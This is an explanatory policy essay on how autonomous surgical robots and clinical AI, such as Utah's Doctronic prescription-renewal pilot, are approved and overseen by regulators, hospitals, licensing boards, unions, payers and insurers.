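In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices under regulations from 2002. As in the EU, independent bodies assess all but the lowest-risk products, and the agency also accepts many devices with the European CE mark. Through its AI Airlock programme, it works with companies to find where current rules fail for AI products. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises separately on whether the National Health Service should pay for a robot that has permission to be sold. Mondaq's *The Rise Of Robot Assisted Surgery* reports that NICE has included 11 surgical robots, six for orthopaedics and five for soft tissue, in a three-year plan to gather evidence while hospitals use them. The government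 also plans national registries of robotic surgery. This arrangement would work well for an autonomous function that has completed its first trials, because hospitals would have to collect results as a condition of using it.

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) reviews devices in Class III, the highest of its three classes, and leaves Class II products made in China to provincial authorities. Its 2021 principles classify AI medical software by whether it helps to make clinical decisions and whether its algorithm is already well established in medicine. Software that gives advice on diagnosis or treatment with an unproven algorithm goes into Class III, while software that only processes images or measurements goes into Class II. The principles cover software that assists a doctor and do not specify what a robot may decide alone, but a robot that chose where to cut would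 be hard to place below Class III. In July 2025 the NMPA announced measures to speed up the development of advanced devices, including medical robots and AI products. MicroPort MedBot would still need the agency's permission to sell the autonomous function it tested on a pig.

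## Approval by hospitals, professional boards and staff

A regulator's permission lets a company sell a robot, but hospitals don't have to use it. The regulator judges the robot for a whole class of patients, but a hospital also has to decide whether its own surgeons can supervise the robot, whether the night staff can set it up, and who would finish the operation if it stopped. A hospital with only one surgeon who removes gallbladders could sensibly turn down a robot that works well in a large teaching hospital.

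### The hospital's own steps

In American hospitals, a committee of clinicians, engineers and finance staff usually reviews the technology and decides whether to buy it. The surgeon who asked for the robot often knows most about it, but may also earn fees from the manufacturer for teaching others to use it. The committee can check this in Open Payments, a federal database of what device companies pay doctors. It should also ask how easily the hospital could stop using the robot. The Washington hospitals that gave up their delivery robots could go back to carrying things by hand, but a hospital that had cut its surgical staff because of a robot might not have the people to operate without it.

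If a hospital wants to study the robot as well as use it, an ethics committee must approve the study. Federal rules define research as a systematic investigation meant to produce knowledge that applies generally. A surgeon who reviews her first 20 cases to improve her own technique is probably not doing research, but one who assigns patients to the robot or to a surgeon and plans to publish the comparison clearly is. Hospitals have some incentive to call early use "quality improvement", because work with that label usually avoids ethics review.

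The medical staff then decide which surgeons receive clinical privileges to use the robot. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires hospitals to keep a list of surgeons and what each may do. For a teleoperated robot, a committee can count how many operations a surgeon has done with it, although the hospital in *Taylor* asked for only two supervised operations. A count is less informative for an autonomous function, because a surgeon could watch 20 faultless operations without having to intervene. Simulated operations with planted errors would test whether the surgeon can recognise an error and intervene.

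Nurses need training and a written policy too. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that scrub nurses, who hand over the instruments, will supervise assistive robots, and that circulating nurses, who work outside the sterile area, will coordinate delivery robots. A hospital would have to define "supervise" before assigning this role. A scrub nurse who thinks the robot is reaching for the wrong tube needs the authority to stop it without asking the surgeon first, and assurance that nobody will discipline her if the robot's choice was correct.

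When a device may have contributed to a death, federal rules require the hospital to report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. The hospital must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. It does not have to report near misses, such as a surgeon stopping the robot just before it clips the wrong duct. Near misses should be much more common than injuries, so a hospital that records them would learn about a fault sooner.

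Someone also needs the power to suspend the robot on the day a problem appears, without waiting for the committee that bought it. Hospitals hesitate to suspend surgeons because they can usually demand a hearing and their careers may suffer. These concerns don't apply to a robot, so the hospital can stop using it first and investigate afterwards.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The main American guidance for hospitals on AI comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership in June 2025 and expected it to reach more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. The partnership's first product, *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 17 September, and the Coalition for Health AI (2025) describes it as a guide to hospitals' internal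 governance.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements of the guidance, including governance, patient privacy, data security, ongoing quality checks and voluntary reporting of safety problems. HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025), a summary from Pennsylvania's hospital association, says hospitals should set up a formal team to manage AI that includes people who understand the technology. The trade magazine 24x7 adds that hospitals should have policies for validating AI locally, and that the two organisations behind the guidance plan more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

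Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. A hospital could therefore ignore it when buying a robot. The guidance is also general enough to suit software that writes up consultations, so a hospital has to work out for itself how closely a surgeon should watch a robot.

Local validation is probably the most useful idea for surgery. Before using a robot on patients, a hospital could run its software on 200 recordings of the hospital's own gallbladder operations. If the software picked the wrong duct in 2% of the hospital's patients, perhaps because the hospital uses a different camera, the test would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one error. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance would be only 45%. A local test can therefore expose a robot that does badly in one hospital, but it cannot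 replace the manufacturer's large trials.

### Whether a robot could hold privileges

Licensing laws are written for human licence-holders. In Oregon, a person must have a licence or certificate from the state board to practise nursing (Nieubuurt, 2025, *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary*). A robot without a licence therefore has no scope of practice. It cannot hold clinical privileges either, because hospitals grant these to licensed practitioners.

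Licensing causes little difficulty when a surgeon supervises the robot, because the law can treat the robot as equipment and the operation as the surgeon's. If nobody qualified is supervising, someone could argue that the company or the hospital is practising medicine without a licence.

A state could in principle license robots. It might examine a robot, limit it to certain operations and withdraw the licence after serious errors. But the FDA already reviews devices, and most licensing boards have few people who could examine software. The threat of losing a licence may also make a surgeon more careful, but it would not change how a robot behaves.

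A hospital can get much of the benefit of a new kind of licence by approving a specific function instead. The approval could name the robot, the software version, the operation, the patients to exclude and the number of people who must watch, and could expire after a year. A new software version would need a new approval. The surgeon would still hold the privilege, but only for the approved function.

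### Laws about titles

Two American states have passed laws to stop machines from passing as clinicians. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reports that nurses in Oregon had become anxious after a company announced AI that could do some of their work for $9 an hour. Travis Nelson, a nurse and state representative, responded with a bill to keep the title "nurse" for people. The governor signed it on 24 June 2025, according to the legislation-tracking website Bill Sponsor.

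As amended, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars a "nonhuman entity" from using any of eight titles or their abbreviations, including registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant. The law is narrower than the original bill, which included the plain word "nurse". The law would therefore bar a company from calling its robot a registered nurse, but apparently not from selling it as Nurabot.

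California's law, which the governor approved in October 2025, covers all licensed health professions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that existing rules on false titles expressly covered only individuals and corporations posing as clinicians. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) also lets professional boards act against anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses a protected title. AI may not imply that its advice or care comes from a licensed person, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

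Both laws protect patients from being misled, which is worthwhile because a patient who thinks a nurse is listening may say different things. But the laws do not restrict what a machine may do, so a robot could draw blood or clip a duct in these states without breaking either law, provided its makers did not present it as a licensed clinician.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah has let software take over part of a doctor's work. A 2024 law allows the state to suspend some of its rules so that companies can test AI. Doctronic, a New York company, used the law to test software that renews prescriptions. The trial is the clearest example of a state deciding for itself when a machine may make a clinical decision, although the software is not a robot.

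A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

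The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
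- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Dinsmore describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The state may have tightened the condition, since the agreement lets the office's director amend the plan in writing.

Under the agreement, the state promises not to enforce its law against unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the terms, but it does not license the software. The state also promises not to discipline clinicians merely because their names appear on renewals that the software authorised, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. As a result, no doctor answers to the board for these prescriptions, even though they carry a doctor's name. Patients can still sue the company. The state's main sanction is to end the agreement, which it can do at any time and for any reason.

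In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says he sees this as "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever people call it. The article also reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's promise covers only its own rules, and the agreement makes the company responsible for any federal permission it needs.

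### The medical board's objection

Members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board say they learned about the state's AI prescription trial from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that they objected to the lack of consultation and believed that renewing prescriptions was a job for licensed practitioners. Some were also concerned about particular drugs on the original list of more than 170, which included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones.

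The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand, and that the board's role was advisory.

The state had a good case against stopping immediately, because a doctor was approving every prescription. But the board was also worried about the later phases, when a doctor would see a renewal only afterwards or not at all. Doctors' financial interest in keeping prescribing to themselves is a reason to check their objections against evidence, but hardly a reason to leave them out. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the board.

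### What the first results show

According to TechTarget, in the first months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

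At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. In the first phase, a doctor could stop all 65. In the third phase, doctors would review only 5% to 10% of renewals, so they would see about three to six of the 65, after the prescriptions had gone out. The rest would go unnoticed unless a pharmacist or patient objected.

A doctor might have disagreed with the software only because they wanted a recent blood test, so not every disagreement is a sign of danger. Two doctors may also disagree about the same renewal, and measuring how often they do would give a fairer comparison. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements, although the state has begun an independent review. Doctors who see the software's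 recommendation before deciding may also agree too readily, as the surgeons given wrong suggestions did.

The phases are also too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, if none of the first 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of 1,250 patients were, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Before the trial, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its chief executive, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That result is encouraging, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

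Another weakness is that the software depends heavily on what patients report, and a patient may not know that her kidney function has fallen. In May, the state considered in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' full health records. The memorandum compares this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because a busy clinic may renew a prescription without speaking to the patient.

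### Utah's later pilots

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots while doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI that also renews prescriptions, and one by Expect Fitness that assigns diagnosis codes and drafts exercises for pelvic floor problems. The third, from Nolla Health, lets software use photographs of the face to choose a first prescription for acne.

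HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla may prescribe only eight acne creams and gels in Utah. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the company must report harm to the state within 24 hours.

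The state seems to have learned from the dispute. It dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla met the medical board before starting. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Prescribing an acne cream goes further than renewing a prescription because nobody has prescribed the drug to the patient before, but the wrong cream is likely to cause no more than red or peeling skin.

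A surgical robot supervised by a surgeon would probably not need a waiver like Utah's, but a robot treating strokes in a hospital without a specialist might. The phases of Utah's waiver would be much harder to use for the stroke robot, because a doctor can correct a bad prescription a week later but cannot undo a torn artery.

### Professional bodies and unions

Doctors' organisations mostly accept AI as an aid and oppose letting it practise alone. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said such tools should have to meet the same high standards as people, and doubted that they could. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked Utah's board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

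Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave a more specific reason in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Similarly, a nurse may notice a red heel while turning a patient. Doctronic's software does ask about side effects, which reduces the loss, but a patient may not mention a symptom she doesn't connect with the drug.

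The American Nurses Association holds that nurses remain accountable for the outcome, which gives them a strong interest in having a say in approval. Dillard-Wright and Smith, who do not speak for the association, reject both the hope that AI will rescue nursing and the fear that it will replace it. They would ask who defined the problem that a machine is supposed to solve. Software that assigns nurses to shifts, for example, could be meant to address a nursing shortage or to reduce spending on nurses, and these problems call for different solutions. They also ask who will deal with the consequences when the technology fails on a ward.

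Unions have used legislation as well as bargaining. The union SEIU California and the California Medical Association sponsored the law on false titles, according to the California Legislature's *AB 489*, an analysis for the final votes. A union contract could guarantee things that such a law leaves out, such as notice before a hospital introduces a robot, paid training, and protection for a nurse who overrides the machine in good faith. A clause that banned all robots would be harder to defend if a lifting robot prevented back injuries.

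### The case for moving faster

Caution also harms patients, though this harm is harder to see. A patient injured by a robot can be identified and may sue, but a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no doctor was free to prescribe more will rarely appear in an incident report.

Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. It also says that patients not taking their medicines as prescribed costs the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Delayed renewals cause only part of that cost, so the software could save only a fraction of it. Margaret Busse, who runs the state's commerce department, argues that automating routine renewals would lower costs and give clinicians more time for complicated patients. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist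 costs $150 to $300.

Supporters can also object that too many people have a veto. If thousands of hospitals each spend a year reviewing the same robot, a good robot will reach patients late, and most of the reviews will repeat each other. Small hospitals, which may have the most to gain, are the least able to do these reviews. The complaint about duplication is fair. Hospitals could share one review of the published evidence and each review only local questions, such as whether their own surgeons catch the robot's mistakes.

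The argument for speed is much weaker when it depends on removing the doctor before anyone has results. In the last phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, no doctor would look at 90% or more of prescription renewals, although a state senator describes the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

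### What people say they would accept

Dillard-Wright and Smith cite data published in 2024 by the consultancy McKinsey showing that nurses' attitudes to AI were mixed but cautiously optimistic. Nurses hoped AI would improve both care and their working lives. A hospital can infer from such findings that staff may be willing to try AI, but it can infer very little about how a particular robot would fare.

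Survey answers depend on what people imagine. A patient who refuses a "robot surgeon" might accept a machine that places two clips while her surgeon watches, and one who agrees in a questionnaire might change her mind on the morning of the operation. People can also misjudge how well a machine will work. A delivery robot may sound helpful in a questionnaire and then get lost between floors, as Moxi did at Good Samaritan.

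Surveys also cannot show whether surgeons would notice an autonomous robot's errors. A surgeon may sincerely say that she would watch the robot closely, but a hospital would have to test her to find out. A hospital could learn more about patients' preferences than a survey would show by offering them a real choice between the robot and a surgeon and recording how many choose each. Even if a large majority chose the robot, that would not show that it was safe, and would not count as consent from the next patient.

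### Payers and malpractice insurers

Medicare usually pays a hospital a fixed amount for each type of inpatient stay, whether or not the surgeon uses a robot. The hospital has to recover the robot's cost elsewhere, such as through shorter stays or fewer staff. An autonomous function may save very little if a surgeon must watch throughout, so the hospital will be under pressure to relax the supervision that made the robot acceptable.

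Payers could counter this by covering operations by an autonomous robot only if the patients enter a trial or registry. Medicare sometimes sets this condition for new treatments, as it did in 2012 for heart valves replaced through a catheter. For robots, it would produce a complete record of operations, which the FDA's injury reports cannot provide.

Malpractice insurers can't legally veto autonomous surgery, but few surgeons would operate without cover. A surgeon should ask in writing whether her policy covers injuries that happen while the robot is acting by itself, and whether it excludes experimental procedures. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and autonomous surgery has hardly any, so they might charge more at first or require the hospital to keep video of each operation. An insurer could do as much for safety as a regulator by requiring surgeons to report what share of the robot's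 errors they catch.

### Approving a robot that places clips

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot function that places clips during gallbladder removal. The surgeon clears the tissue, obtains the critical view of safety and marks the cystic duct and artery. The robot then positions and closes each clip by itself while she watches, and she does the cutting. The table shows a reasonable order of approval in the United States. Some steps could overlap, and hospitals would divide the work differently.

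| Order | Who must agree | On what evidence | How they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FDA and an ethics committee, for trials in patients | Bench and animal tests, and a tested way to take over | Stop the trial |
| 2 | FDA, for sale | Results in patients, including how often surgeons caught errors | Restrict or end the authorisation |
| 3 | Hospital technology committee | Error rates in similar patients and a test on local recordings | Suspend the robot |
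| 4 | Malpractice insurers and payers | Trial results and the hospital's supervision rules | Exclude it from cover or stop paying |
| 5 | Nursing leaders | Written duties and results of team drills | Ask the hospital to suspend it |
| 6 | Medical staff, for each surgeon | Simulations with planted errors, then observed operations | Suspend the surgeon's privilege |
| 7 | The surgeon, for each patient | Scans, inflammation and the view during surgery | Place the clips by hand |
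| 8 | The patient | What the robot does, its results and the alternative | Refuse at any time before the anaesthetic |

The table omits licensing boards because they do not approve devices in advance. They can still investigate a surgeon or nurse after a complaint, so a hospital would be wise to ask for their views before the first operation, which Utah's experience suggests is easier than arguing with them afterwards.

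The hospital's rules should leave time for the surgeon to intervene. If she needs about four seconds to take over, the robot could hold each open clip in position for five seconds before closing it. With six clips, that adds half a minute to the operation. Any member of the team should be able to stop the robot during the pause.

The committee should also decide beforehand what would make it suspend the function. If the robot were as safe as surgeons, with 3 duct injuries per 1,000 operations, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one injury in the first 100 patients. Abandoning the robot after a single injury would therefore often mean rejecting one that is as safe as surgeons. The chance of two or more injuries in 100 operations would be only about 4%, so a second injury would be a much stronger reason to stop. The hospital could pause after the first injury to study the video and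 the robot's log, and stop using the function after a second unless the investigation clearly found another cause.

Counting the clips that surgeons refuse would give the committee an earlier warning. If surgeons in the trials moved 1 clip in 100 and the hospital's surgeons move 5 in 100, something is wrong with the robot, the choice of patients or the way surgeons mark the duct, and the committee can find out which before anyone is hurt.

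When the manufacturer updates the software, the hospital should go back to the third step, even if the FDA has already agreed to the change. It can run the new version on the same local recordings and compare the results. Until it has done so, its surgeons should use the old version or place the clips themselves.
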